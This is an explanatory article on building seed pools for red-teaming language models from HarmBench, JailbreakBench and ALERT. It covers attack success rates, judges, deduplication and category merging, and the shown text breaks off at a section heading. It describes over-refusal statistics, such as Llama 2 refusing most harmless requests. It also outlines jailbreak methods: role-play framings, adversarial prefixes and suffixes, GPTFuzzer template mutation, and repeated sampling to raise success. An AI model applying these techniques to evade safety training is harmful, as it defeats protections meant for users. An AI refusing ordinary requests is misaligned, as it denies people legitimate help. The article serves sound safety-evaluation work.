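# Public safety benchmarks such as HarmBench, JailbreakBench and ALERT as seed pools for evaluating language models

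## What is a seed pool, and how does it differ from a benchmark score?

Companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or building a weapon. Evaluators test how well that training holds by sending a model harmful requests and examining its responses. Researchers have published dozens of collections of such requests, including HarmBench, JailbreakBench and ALERT. Each is a safety benchmark, a fixed set of prompts sorted by kind of harm and usually published with a scoring method, so that different people can run the same test on different models and compare the results.

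An evaluator can also treat the same prompts as seeds. A seed is a stored request or scenario that someone sends to a model unchanged or uses as the starting point for new tests. A seed pool is a collection of seeds, with category labels and source records, from which an evaluation draws. A benchmark score is one of several results that an evaluator can get from a pool. People usually quote all of these results as a percentage of successful attacks, and for the same prompts and model, one percentage can be several times another.

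### The parts of a test

Every test needs a seed, a target model (the model under test) and a judge. The judge is the model, classifier or person that decides whether a response is unsafe, together with the rubric and threshold it uses. Some tests also use a test generator, a model or program that turns the seed into a new test before anything reaches the target model.

A seed pool might store the request "Explain how to do X", where X is a type of payment fraud, with the label "fraud" and the publication it came from. In the simplest test, the evaluator sends the request to the target model, which may refuse, give instructions, or respond with something in between. The judge applies its rubric to the request and reply (perhaps "unsafe if the reply contains steps that would help someone carry out X") and returns 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. A test generator could rewrite the request before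 it reaches the target model, for example as a question from a novelist whose character does X. The judge should still check the reply against the original aim, so a reply that continues the story but contains no usable account of X scores 0.

Microsoft builds this separation into PyRIT, its open-source framework for testing AI systems. A PyRIT seed can be a prompt, which is the text sent to the target, or an objective, which states the attacker's goal and gives the judge a criterion for scoring. If the evaluator supplies only an objective, most PyRIT attacks send the objective itself to the target.

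A benchmark score depends a good deal on the judge, the method used to decide whether each reply is unsafe. In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) labelled 7,700 replies by hand as full refusal, partial refusal (the model adopts the assigned role but withholds the harmful content), partial compliance (the content comes with warnings) or full compliance. They counted both kinds of compliance as unsafe, then tested several automatic judges on a fifth of the replies. Searching for stock refusal phrases matched the human labels 71% of the time and caught only 34% of the unsafe replies. GPT-4, given written definitions, matched the labels 92% of the time, and a small classifier trained on the remaining replies matched them 96% of the time. The classifier had an advantage because its training replies came from attacks that used the same disguises, though with different questions. Even so,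 replacing the phrase search with either of the better judges would produce a very different score from the same replies.

The score itself is usually an attack success rate (ASR): the share of tests in which the judge finds that the target model gave the unsafe response sought. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

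where $y$ is the harmful behaviour that the tester tries to elicit, $g$ is the method that produces the $N$ test prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$, $f_T(x_i)$ is the reply of the target model $f$ when it generates $T$ tokens (word fragments), and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 or 0. Pooling the tests for all behaviours gives a rate for the whole collection.

Suppose a pool holds 100 seeds, ten of them about fraud, and the evaluator sends each one once. The judge marks seven replies unsafe, so the ASR is 7/100, or 7%. If four of the seven came from fraud seeds, the rate for fraud is 4/10, or 40%, and the rate for the other seeds is 3/90, or about 3%. The same model would have had a higher overall ASR if fraud seeds had made up a larger share of the pool.

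### Hazard and technique, replay and adaptation

"Fraud" in that example is a hazard category, the kind of harm that a request aims at. The novelist is a technique, a way of getting the model to comply. A tester can combine almost any request with almost any technique. Yu and colleagues kept 100 harmful questions in one file and 77 human-written templates, each with a slot for a question, in another. Combining every template with every question gives the 7,700 prompts behind their labelled replies. Microsoft's *Contributing Datasets to PyRIT* likewise treats "jailbreak templates" (a jailbreak is a prompt built to get around a model's safety training) and "harm benchmarks" as different kinds of dataset. A pool can therefore cover many hazards and still contain only one technique, asking outright.

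Replay means sending seeds to the target model unchanged. Adaptation means changing a seed's wording, setting or form of interaction to make a new test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) puts both into one notation, where an attack is a transformation $\tau$ that takes a base prompt $P$ to a new prompt $P'$, and replay is the special case $\tau(P) = P$.

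An example from Yu and colleagues shows how a benchmark score and a seed pool can lead to different conclusions. One jailbreak template worked on an older version of ChatGPT but failed on an updated one, so a tester who only replayed old attacks would have recorded a fix. With extra text in front of it, the same template worked on both versions.

### One set of prompts, two kinds of number

Suppose an evaluator sends the same 100 prompts, once each and unchanged, to two models, with the same settings and the same judge. If the first model gives unsafe replies to 7 prompts and the second to 20, the prompts cannot be the reason for the difference. This comparison works only if everything else stays fixed. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine distinct evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks. They also found that the number of tokens a model generated could alone change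 the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% under an older scoring method, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens.

A second evaluator uses the same file as raw material, rewriting the prompts, trying again, and keeping only what works. This exploration finds failures that the original wording would not have exposed, and its natural product is a list of those failures. The evaluator can easily compute a rate too, but it would reflect how hard they searched as well as how the model behaves.

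The score also depends on what the evaluator counts. Suppose the second evaluator makes ten variants of each of the 100 prompts, and the judge marks 50 of the 1,000 replies unsafe. The score is 5% if the evaluator counts tests. If those 50 replies came from 40 of the original prompts, it is 40% when counting prompts with at least one unsafe reply. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite its name, an ASR commonly describes the share of attack *goals* met, not the share of attacks that worked, and that papers differ in how they combine many attempts into one verdict per goal.

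The arithmetic of repeated attempts is unforgiving. If a prompt has probability $p$ of drawing an unsafe reply on one try, and tries are independent, the probability of at least one unsafe reply in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$, one try succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of 50 tries succeeds about 39% of the time, and at least one of 392 succeeds 98% of the time. The figure of 392 comes from a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported an ASR of 89% for their own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival. They sampled 392 replies per prompt for their own method and submitted the most promising one to the judge, but used only one reply per prompt for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues critiqued this comparison and reran the experiment on the same 100 prompts. The one-try success rate stayed near 20% at all but the most random sampling settings, while the rate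 of at least one success in 49 tries rose as they increased the randomness.

The measured success rate can rise even when the prompts stay the same. On another set of 160 prompts, an earlier study had reported a one-try replay rate of 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same prompts 50 times each at high randomness and got 83%. Their judge was not identical to the original one, so the gap is approximate, but the change of judge is unlikely to explain most of it. The lower rate estimates how often a single plain request gets through, and the higher rate estimates how often a persistent person would eventually get through. Both are useful, but comparing one model's lower rate with another's higher rate is a mistake.

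### Where the idea came from

The term "seed" comes from fuzzing, a software-testing technique that Yu and colleagues trace to work by Miller and colleagues in 1990. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of random or semi-random inputs to try to make it crash. It starts with a pool of one or more seed inputs, picks one, mutates it, runs the program on the mutant, and adds the mutant to the pool if the result is interesting. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual for a widely available fuzzer, recommends starting with a varied set of valid and invalid inputs, which for a graphics library might be small image files. The fuzzer saves a mutated file whenever it triggers code that no earlier file had reached. In a second mode, it runs the program on each file in a given list without mutating any of them, so developers can check that old inputs still cause no trouble. Software testers were therefore both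 adapting and replaying inputs from the same corpus well before anyone did either with a chatbot.

Automated testing of language models began without a seed pool. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one model to write questions, a second model (a chatbot with 280 billion parameters) to answer them, and a classifier to flag offensive answers. "Red teaming" means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. From a one-line instruction, the first model produced half a million distinct questions, and 3.7% of them drew offensive answers, 18,444 in all. Perez and colleagues then gave some of those successful questions back to the generator as examples to imitate, so the questions served as seeds, though not under that name. They also trained the generator to provoke offensive answers, which raised its success rate above 40%. By then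 it was mostly exploiting one weakness, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

GPTFuzzer, which Yu and colleagues built in 2023, combined the two lines of work. It picks a jailbreak template from a pool, uses a language model to mutate it, inserts a harmful question, sends the result to the target and keeps the new template if the judge reports success. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best of the 77 human-written templates had worked on 20 of the 100 questions, and all 77 together had worked on 54. GPTFuzzer reached success rates above 90%, even when it started from templates that had failed. Part of that gain came from making more attempts, since in one experiment the program could make up to 500 on each of the 46 questions for which no template had worked.

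Two features of GPTFuzzer need adjustment before they can be applied to benchmark pools. First, its seeds are techniques, whereas the seeds in a safety benchmark are mostly requests. Second, it keeps whatever succeeds, while libFuzzer keeps whatever reaches new code. Language models have no ready equivalent of new code, so a pool that grows by success alone can fill up with variations on one trick, as happened with the "invisible" questions.

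### Who works this way now, and what else they could use

Several open-source toolkits now load public benchmarks directly. PyRIT had twelve ready-made datasets in February 2025, according to Kim (2025). By May 2026, Microsoft's *Loading Built-in Datasets* listed 65, including HarmBench, JailbreakBench, ALERT and a group of datasets from Microsoft's own testers. Each stored seed had fields for harm categories and source. Promptfoo's *Evaluating LLM safety with HarmBench* explains how to send 400 HarmBench requests, or a chosen category of them, to a bare model or to a finished application built on one. Promptfoo calls HarmBench a "static dataset" and advises combining it with tests generated on the spot. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tends to favour fixed tests. Its *Inspect Evals*, a repository created with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, packages benchmarks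 as evaluations that anyone can run. The repository is still in active development and released a new version in November 2026. The "Safeguards" section of UK AISI's *Evals* catalogue includes StrongREJECT (324 samples), AgentHarm (176) and FORTRESS (500), which has a separate scoring rubric for every prompt. That section does not include HarmBench, JailbreakBench or ALERT, so the best-known benchmarks are not a default everywhere.

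Seeds can also come from sources other than public benchmarks. People can write them by hand for the system being tested. In *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, a survey of the field, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) say that human experts devise creative attacks, but that the work is expensive and crowdworkers often rely on formulas. A model can generate seeds cheaply, as in the experiments of Perez and colleagues, but they tend to be repetitive. Seeds can also be drawn from logs of real use. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Scales of Justitia*, describe ToxicChat, a dataset built from queries that real users sent to open-source chatbots. Models trained on earlier collections of harmful text did poorly on it, which suggests that invented examples differ from real traffic.

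These sources overlap with benchmarks despite their separate labels. HarmBench uses handwritten requests guided by a summary of four companies' usage policies, and ToxicChat is one of PyRIT's 65 built-in datasets. A benchmark-derived pool differs in that someone else has already chosen, labelled and published the seeds. This saves the evaluator a great deal of work, but it also gives the target model's developers the same access to the prompts.

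## What do HarmBench, JailbreakBench and ALERT contain?

Three research teams published these collections in the first half of 2024. HarmBench has 510 entries, JailbreakBench has 100 harmful ones and ALERT has about 45,000, but these totals count different things. An entry in HarmBench or JailbreakBench is a behaviour, which is one distinct harmful thing a model might do, described in a sentence or two. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues count two phrasings of one request as a single behaviour because they treat rewording as part of the attacker's job. An entry in ALERT is a prompt, and many of its prompts are reworded or disguised versions of others, so ALERT is not ninety times as broad as HarmBench even though it has about ninety times as many entries.

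### HarmBench

Researchers from the University of Illinois, the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Microsoft built HarmBench as a common test for automated attack methods, so they needed requests that most reasonable people would want a public chatbot to refuse.

GPT-4 condensed the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into the summary that guided HarmBench's handwritten requests. The researchers made repeated passes to remove or alter "dual-intent" requests, which many people would make for innocent reasons. One of their examples is encryption code, which security developers and ransomware authors both need. This filtering makes results easier to interpret, because few people would defend a compliant reply as reasonable. It also makes HarmBench a poor source of seeds for testing how a model handles ambiguous requests.

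Each request has a hazard category, one of seven: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment and bullying, illegal activities, and general harm. It also has a type, which describes its form:

- The 200 **standard** requests are single, self-contained sentences, modelled on older collections.
- The 100 **contextual** requests each come with a passage of background text. One gives a profile of an invented voter and asks for a misleading message tailored to that person.
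- The 100 **copyright** requests ask for the text of a book or song.
- The 110 **multimodal** requests each refer to an image.

HarmBench's contextual requests counter a common objection to such benchmarks, that a search engine would supply the same information. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 random requests from each of several sets. The searches found answers to half of the requests from AdvBench, an older collection, and to none of HarmBench's contextual requests. The sample is small, but one would expect this result when requests depend on details that appear nowhere else.

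A HarmBench score may be based on 200, 400 or 510 requests. The 200 standard requests need only a text prompt and one judge. Adding the contextual and copyright requests makes 400, the full text set, and requires a second judge. The full 510 are suitable only for models that accept images.

The choice of requests can change the result a great deal. When Mazeika and colleagues sent the requests unchanged, Qwen 72B Chat complied with 8.5% of the standard ones but 18.3% of all the text requests, while SOLAR 10.7B complied with 74.0% and 61.3%. Two effects probably explain these differences. Across all their attacks on open models, contextual requests succeeded more often than standard ones, and copyright requests rarely succeeded because the judge used for them is stricter.

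That stricter judge compares hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, of passages in the reply with hashes of the original work, and records a success only if the protected text appears. For everything else, the judge is a version of Llama 2 13B that the team trained for the purpose. It agreed with human labels about 93% of the time. It counts any clear attempt as a success, even malicious code that would not run, because the team wanted to separate compliance from ability. An evaluator who wants to measure how much real help a model gave needs a different judge.

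HarmBench is also officially split into 100 validation requests and 410 test requests. Researchers may develop their attacks and defences on the validation requests, but may not tune them on the test requests or on requests with the same meaning. The validation set contains 40 standard requests and 20 of each other type, which leaves 320 text requests for testing. The total reported for a text-only model therefore also depends on whether the evaluator follows the split.

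The HarmBench paper compared 18 attack methods on 33 models, but its results are dated, since its newest targets were models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. The requests have dated less, because each states a specific aim that a judge can still check after an evaluator adapts the request. The contextual requests are especially useful as seeds, since the evaluator can replace the background text and keep the aim. HarmBench has no harmless requests for comparison, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

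### JailbreakBench

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) built *JailbreakBench* mainly to make research on jailbreak attacks reproducible. Many attack papers withheld their successful prompts, and others relied on commercial models that kept changing. JailbreakBench contains an archive of attack prompts, a dataset of requests, a standard scoring procedure and a public leaderboard.

JailbreakBench's archive holds finished attacks, each combining a request with a technique, along with the model's reply and the verdict on that reply. Its dataset, JBB-Behaviors, holds requests with no technique applied. When people say they use JailbreakBench as a seed pool, they usually mean this dataset.

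JailbreakBench's dataset has 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. The categories are harassment and discrimination, malware and hacking, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and deception, disinformation, sexual content, privacy, expert advice, and government decision-making. Each row contains a short name, the request, the opening words of a compliant answer (which some attack methods try to force), the category and the source. The source field lists 55 requests as original, 18 as from AdvBench, and 27 as from a 2023 red-teaming competition whose material later went into HarmBench.

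Categories of equal size stop any one hazard from dominating the total, but ten requests give only weak evidence about a single category. Suppose a model would comply with a fifth of all fraud requests. If the ten in the dataset were a random sample, the chance that the model would refuse all of them is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

Two of JailbreakBench's categories, expert advice and government decisions, may also be doubtful tests of refusal. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built another benchmark partly from older sets. They excluded prompts that the original compilers had labelled as government or politics, lobbying, or unlawful practice, because models almost always answered them without any attack. The two JailbreakBench categories cover similar requests, and some developers may not want their models to refuse them.

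#### What the benign counterparts measure

Each harmful request in JailbreakBench has a harmless partner on the same topic. For example, one harmful request asks for a plan for a fake charity that enriches its founder, and its partner asks for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. A model that reacts to the topic or to an alarming word, rather than to what the user wants, will refuse both requests instead of only the harmful one.

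An evaluator can then report both the share of harmful requests and the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Suppose two models each refuse 95 of the 100 harmful requests, so they look identical on those requests alone. If one also refuses 60 of the harmless partners and the other refuses 9, the gap between the two rates is 35 points for the first model and 86 for the second.

Chao and colleagues found that Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, refused 9% of the harmless requests, while Llama 2 refused more than 60%. Three of the four attacks in the paper succeeded on at most 3% of the harmful requests against Llama 2, but these low rates are less impressive given how many harmless requests the model also refused. Part of this caution may have come from the long instructions to avoid harmful content that the team gave Llama 2 at the start of each conversation.

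Chao and colleagues say that some requests in the harmless set are borderline and that companies might disagree about whether to refuse them. They present the set as a quick check for over-cautious models, and their leaderboard flags any model or defence that refuses more than 90% of it. The set does not measure the quality of the answers. It also covers only topics close to those of harmful requests, so a model will usually refuse a larger share of the set than of ordinary users' requests.

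JailbreakBench uses Llama 3 70B with a written rubric to judge responses to its harmful requests. This judge agreed with the majority of three human experts on 91% of 300 examples. GPT-4 did about as well, but the team chose Llama because anyone can download it and it will not change without notice. JailbreakBench has no separate test portion. Instead, the team forbids people who submit attacks or defences from using the official judge to develop them.

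JailbreakBench works best as a small, balanced pool for quick comparisons and as a source of matched pairs of harmful and benign requests. An evaluator who adapts a harmful seed can make the same change to its benign partner to see whether the new wording exposed a weakness or just made the model more likely to refuse. The set has no images or background documents, and it has too few requests for detailed work on any one hazard.

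### ALERT

Llama 2 also did extremely well on ALERT, giving safe replies to 99.98% of the plain prompts. In *ALERT*, Tedeschi, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) read some of its replies and praised their balance of safety and helpfulness. But this was the same 7-billion-parameter chat model that refused most of JailbreakBench's harmless requests. ALERT could not detect that problem because all its prompts are meant to be harmful. Tedeschi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend separate tests of helpfulness and evasiveness.

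ALERT is the work of researchers at eight institutions, among them Sapienza University of Rome, the company Babelscape and TU Darmstadt. They wanted results detailed enough to compare with a particular law or company policy, so they began with a two-level taxonomy. It has six broad categories, divided into 32 narrow ones:

- hate speech and discrimination (8)
- criminal planning (8)
- regulated or controlled substances (5)
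- guns and illegal weapons (5)
- sexual content (3)
- suicide and self-harm (3)

Where HarmBench has one category for illegal activities, ALERT has separate labels for theft, tax evasion and kidnapping, among others.

The prompts come mostly from an existing source. Anthropic had earlier released a collection of conversations, about 39,000 by Souly and colleagues' count, in which crowdworkers tried to get harmful replies from language models. Tedeschi and colleagues took the first human message from each conversation and discarded the rest. Many of these messages were innocent (one asked for a workout routine), so the team filtered them in stages:

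1. They wrote a list of keywords for each narrow category and matched the messages against it.
2. If a message matched several categories, a classifier chose the most probable one.
3. If it matched none, a language model decided whether it had anything to do with safety, and the classifier then labelled those that did.

This left about 10,000 prompts, but some categories still had too few. To get at least 100 in each category, the team wrote templates such as "Help me evade taxes in {state}", filled the slots from lists and had a language model paraphrase the results. That brought the plain part of ALERT to about 15,000 prompts.

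Each step affects how far an evaluator can trust the seeds. The keyword and classifier labels were right for 94% of a sample of 100 prompts, and at that rate about 600 of the 10,000 filtered prompts are in the wrong category. Keeping only the first message loses any attack that a crowdworker built up over several turns. The templates increase the number of prompts more than their variety. A category may have well over 100 prompts, but if many share a few templates, a model that refuses one will probably refuse most of the others.

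The second part of ALERT contains about 30,000 prompts that Tedeschi and colleagues adapted using four techniques: adding adversarial text before a request, adding it after, altering a few words or characters, and wrapping the request in a role-playing scenario. Replaying these prompts tests a model against publicly known techniques from 2024 or earlier, and a current model's success against those is weak evidence that it would resist newer ones. ALERT's plain prompts are usually better raw material for a test generator, because there is no old technique to remove first.

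The judge is Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that agreed with human judgement on 97 of 100 samples. Since Llama Guard is based on Llama 2, the team checked Llama 2's result with an unrelated tool from Google, which also found no harmful replies. *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (2024) uses the newer Llama Guard 3 8B instead, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original ones. It gives the sizes of the two parts as 14,000 and 31,000.

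ALERT reports the share of safe replies, the reverse of an attack success rate. The overall score pools all the prompts, so it depends on how many fall in each category, which largely reflects what Anthropic's crowdworkers happened to ask about. The scores for individual categories are more informative. GPT-4 scored 99.18% overall in 2024, but only 82.07% on cannabis. Tedeschi and colleagues do not treat the cannabis score as a plain failure, since cannabis is legal in some countries. They designed the taxonomy to allow adjustments such as dropping that category and recalculating the overall score.

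ALERT suits an evaluator who needs many seeds on a narrow hazard, or who wants to sample from a wide range and has time to check the sample by hand. It is less suitable for adapting prompts without checking them first. Some prompts are opinions or provocations with no clear task, so a judge has no specific aim to look for after a test generator has changed the wording. Souly and colleagues make a related criticism of the Anthropic data, which nobody had filtered for repetition, vagueness or whether a request could be answered. Tedeschi and colleagues filtered it for relevance to safety, which does not solve those problems.

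### The three side by side

| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Behaviour | Behaviour | Prompt |
| Size | 510 (200 standard, 100 contextual, 100 copyright, 110 multimodal) | 100 harmful, 100 matched harmless | About 15,000 plain, about 30,000 adversarial |
| Hazard categories | 7 | 10 | 6 broad, 32 narrow |
| Source | Handwritten, guided by four companies' policies | 55 original, 27 from the 2023 competition and HarmBench, 18 from AdvBench | Crowdworkers' messages to Anthropic's models, plus templates |
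| Judge | Trained Llama 2 13B; hash matching for copyright | Llama 3 70B with a rubric | Llama Guard |
| Split | 100 validation, 410 test | None | None |

All three teams released their data and code publicly, but each repository has its own licence, and borrowed prompts may carry the terms of the set they came from. Souly and colleagues borrowed prompts from seven sources and direct users to the original licences. Anyone who merges several benchmarks into one pool should record each seed's licence, especially if the pool is for commercial use or republication.

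### Shared ancestry

Several well-known benchmarks have prompts with related origins, so similar results on them may confirm each other less than an evaluator would think.

The most important shared predecessor is AdvBench, a set of 520 requests that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 with a paper on automated attacks. A language model generated the requests, and many are near-duplicates. JailbreakBench took 18 of its 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. Zou also helped create HarmBench, whose standard requests are partly modelled on AdvBench's.

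StrongREJECT has 313 prompts in six categories, though the copy that UK AISI packages is slightly larger. Souly and colleagues, who built the benchmark, wrote or generated 221 of the prompts and took 25 from AdvBench, 35 from a set known as DAN, and 32 from five other sources. They removed prompts that closely resembled one they had already kept, then those that any of nine well-known models would answer, and finally those that were vague, unanswerable or too dangerous to publish answers to. Only about one in twenty AdvBench prompts passed these filters.

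StrongREJECT contains only requests that all nine models in its test refused, so those models and others like them will do well when an evaluator replays it. This selection suits the benchmark's purpose, which is to measure how much an attack adds, but it also makes a low replay rate almost certain.

Two 2026 studies of deliberate tampering with a model's weights had to deal with the overlaps, and their handling of the data applies to any evaluation. *SAFETYEDIT* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed nine of the 200 standard HarmBench requests, leaving 191, because they overlapped with JailbreakBench and the paper was to report the two benchmarks separately. It also used a version of StrongREJECT without the AdvBench requests. That version has 288 prompts, 25 fewer than the original.

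The nine removals are far fewer than the 27 requests that JailbreakBench lists as coming from the competition and HarmBench, probably because the source field records where a request came from, while a search for overlap finds only requests that are still recognisably the same in both sets. Some competition requests may have been changed or left out when HarmBench was compiled. An evaluator who relies on matching text will therefore tend to underestimate how closely two sets are related.

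In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) found that 256 AdvBench prompts they had used to prepare their experiment made up 8% of their JailbreakBench sample and 5% of their StrongREJECT sample. The JailbreakBench figure is about what we would expect, since JailbreakBench inherited 18 requests from AdvBench and 256 prompts are roughly half of AdvBench, which predicts an overlap of about nine. When they removed the shared prompts and ran the tests again, the results stayed within the margin of error, so the overlap had not created the finding in this case.

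Removing copies is therefore worth doing, but it deals with the smaller part of the problem, because the remaining requests still resemble one another. The people who wrote them worked from the same few companies' policies, imitated the same earlier sets and mostly asked for harmful things outright, in one English sentence. A model could learn to refuse requests written in that style without learning to refuse differently worded requests with the same aim.

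Suppose a model has passed JailbreakBench, and an evaluator wants to know whether it refuses harmful requests in general or only those in the familiar style. A model that refuses in general would also pass a second benchmark. If that benchmark is closely related to the first, a model that refuses only the familiar style might pass it 90% of the time, so a pass raises the odds of general refusal by a factor of $1/0.9$, or about 1.1. If the second benchmark is unrelated and such a model would pass only 30% of the time, the factor is $1/0.3$, or about 3.3. These percentages are invented, but they show that a second pass is much stronger evidence of general refusal when a model that refuses only the familiar style would probably fail.

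Disagreement between related sets can be more revealing, because a shared style cannot explain it. JailbreakBench records the source of each request, which allows such a comparison within one dataset. In 2024, one automated attack on Vicuna succeeded for 83% of the requests from AdvBench and 81% of those from the competition and HarmBench, but for only 58% of those written for JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute such gaps to the mix of categories, since the new requests cover hazards that older sets neglected, and they may well be right. Someone who had tested only the inherited requests would have overestimated how well the attack worked on the new ones.

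ALERT is the least closely related of the three collections, since most of its prompts began as messages from crowdworkers. Agreement between ALERT and JailbreakBench is therefore better evidence than agreement between JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. All three collections consist of single English messages, so none can show how a model behaves in a long conversation or another language.

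## How is a seed pool selected from published benchmarks?

An evaluator who wants wider coverage than one benchmark offers can merge several and cut the merged pool to a manageable size. This takes seven steps: putting the records into one format, aligning the hazard categories, removing near-duplicates, dropping vague or harmless items, balancing the categories, reserving some seeds for a final test, and recording where each seed came from. Much of this work is clerical, but mistakes change the final scores and can't be detected from them.

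*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) merged seven public sources, including HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, into a pool of about 43,000 prompts to study whether models that write out their reasoning put harmful content there even when the final answer is safe. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used harmful requests from ten benchmarks as seeds for conversations of two to six turns, and also drew on five sets of existing conversations.

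### One format and one set of categories

Benchmarks store their requests under different field names. In JailbreakBench, the "Goal" field holds the request, while the "Behavior" field holds only a short name, such as "Phishing". In ALERT, the "prompt" field holds the request, according to Babelscape's page for the dataset. A script that read the wrong JailbreakBench field would send the target model only the short name, get a harmless answer and record a pass.

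Each record needs a field for background text, because HarmBench's contextual requests refer to a document the model cannot otherwise see. It also needs a field for the judge, because HarmBench's copyright requests have their own judge. ALERT's disguised prompts have an extra field that names the technique. If the evaluator drops that field, plain and disguised requests end up in one group, and the replay rate averages over both.

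Li and colleagues mapped every source to one prompt column and one source label. They kept other details, such as the original category and attack type, for their analysis but did not show them to the models.

The categories are harder to merge than the fields, because the benchmarks divide up harm differently:

| Hazard | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crime | Cybercrime | Malware and hacking | Cybercrime |
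| False information | Misinformation | Disinformation | Propaganda |
| Fraud | No separate category | Fraud and deception | Part of "other crime" |
| Illegal drugs | Combined with chemical and biological weapons | No separate category | Drugs |
| Copyright | Copyright violations | No separate category | No separate category |
| Professional advice | No separate category | Expert advice | No separate category |

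If the evaluator keeps the original labels, the results have separate rows for misinformation, disinformation and propaganda, and no rate for false information as a whole. Adopting one benchmark's scheme for everything also loses information. ALERT has the most categories of the three, but it groups fraud with arson, plagiarism and gambling offences, so JailbreakBench's fraud category would disappear. The later dataset *alert v2* merges many other benchmarks into ALERT and puts every prompt into ALERT's categories, which have no obvious place for a copyright request. Song and colleagues instead had GPT-5 group the category labels of all the public datasets into 26 narrow categories and nine broad ones.

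A table of equivalent labels cannot settle every case, so someone has to read HarmBench's requests about drugs and weapons to decide which narrower label each one needs. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a thorough way to check such decisions for data used to train a safety classifier. The team converted the old labels with a table, then had a language model check each example against the new definitions. Several other models independently labelled the doubtful examples. The team discarded an example if the models disagreed on whether it was safe, and reviewed it if they disagreed only on the category. The discard rule needs more caution when building an evaluation pool, because the examples it removes are often the borderline requests on which target models differ most.

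### Near-duplicates

A request that appears 20 times in a pool counts 20 times in the score, so one weakness can look like 20 separate ones. Evaluators usually look for repeats by comparing either the wording or the meaning of prompts.

#### Token overlap and MinHash

The first method treats each prompt as a set of tokens and computes the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens two prompts share divided by the number that appear in either:

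$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

One of ALERT's templates produces both "Help me evade taxes in Ohio" and "Help me evade taxes in Texas". If each word is a token, the two sentences share five of their seven distinct tokens, so their Jaccard similarity is $J = 5/7$, or about 0.71.

A pool of 43,000 prompts contains about 924 million pairs, and MinHash avoids comparing them all in full. A hash function assigns each token an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each prompt. Every token in two prompts' combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the prompts get the same minimum only if the token with that number is in both. The chance of a match is therefore $J$. With 100 hash functions, each prompt becomes a list of 100 numbers, and the share of positions where two lists agree is an estimate of $J$.

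Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) then picks out the pairs worth comparing. It cuts each list into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers and compares two prompts only if they agree on at least one whole band. The probability of this is

$$1-(1-J^{r})^{b}.$$

With 20 bands of five numbers, the program is almost certain to compare a pair with $J = 0.8$. It compares about 47% of pairs with $J = 0.5$ and about 5% of pairs with $J = 0.3$.

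Li and colleagues used this method, which is fast and good at finding copies and lightly edited templates but misses paraphrases. "Explain how to do X" and "Give me the steps for carrying out X" share only one of their 12 distinct words, so $J$ is about 0.08, whereas "Explain how to do X" and "Explain how to do Y" share four of six, so $J$ is about 0.67 even if X and Y are very different crimes.

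#### Embedding similarity

The second method uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Song and colleagues treated requests with a similarity above 0.7 as duplicates. The ten benchmarks they used contained 7,047 requests, and 3,010 distinct ones remained after merging and filtering.

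Comparing embeddings catches many rewordings that token overlap misses, but it can also mark different requests about the same subject as duplicates. This is a particular risk with JailbreakBench, because each of its harmless requests was written to match the topic of a harmful one. Deduplicating the two sets together could delete these harmless controls, so it is safer to deduplicate each set separately.

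#### Choosing the threshold

With token overlap and a threshold of 0.7, a program would keep only one tax prompt for all the states with one-word names. At 0.8, it would keep a prompt for nearly every state. The lower threshold is clearly better here, but it also makes the program more likely to merge "how to do X" with "how to do Y".

HarmBench shows how hard it is to judge a threshold from the totals. Its designers had already counted two phrasings of a request as one behaviour, yet only 155 of the 200 HarmBench requests in MultiBreak's collection were kept as distinct. Some of the other 45 probably matched requests in other benchmarks, while others may have been different requests that happened to score above 0.7. The only way to find out is to read the discarded pairs, so an evaluator should read a sample of pairs from just above and just below a threshold before settling on it, and then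 publish the threshold. Li and colleagues don't give a threshold when they describe their own step, so anyone repeating it would have to look in their code.

The evaluator must also decide which copy to keep. Song and colleagues kept the one that had worked best as an attack. This suits a benchmark meant to be difficult, but it raises the attack success rate (ASR) of every model tested on it. Choosing a copy at random avoids this increase.

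### Vague and harmless items

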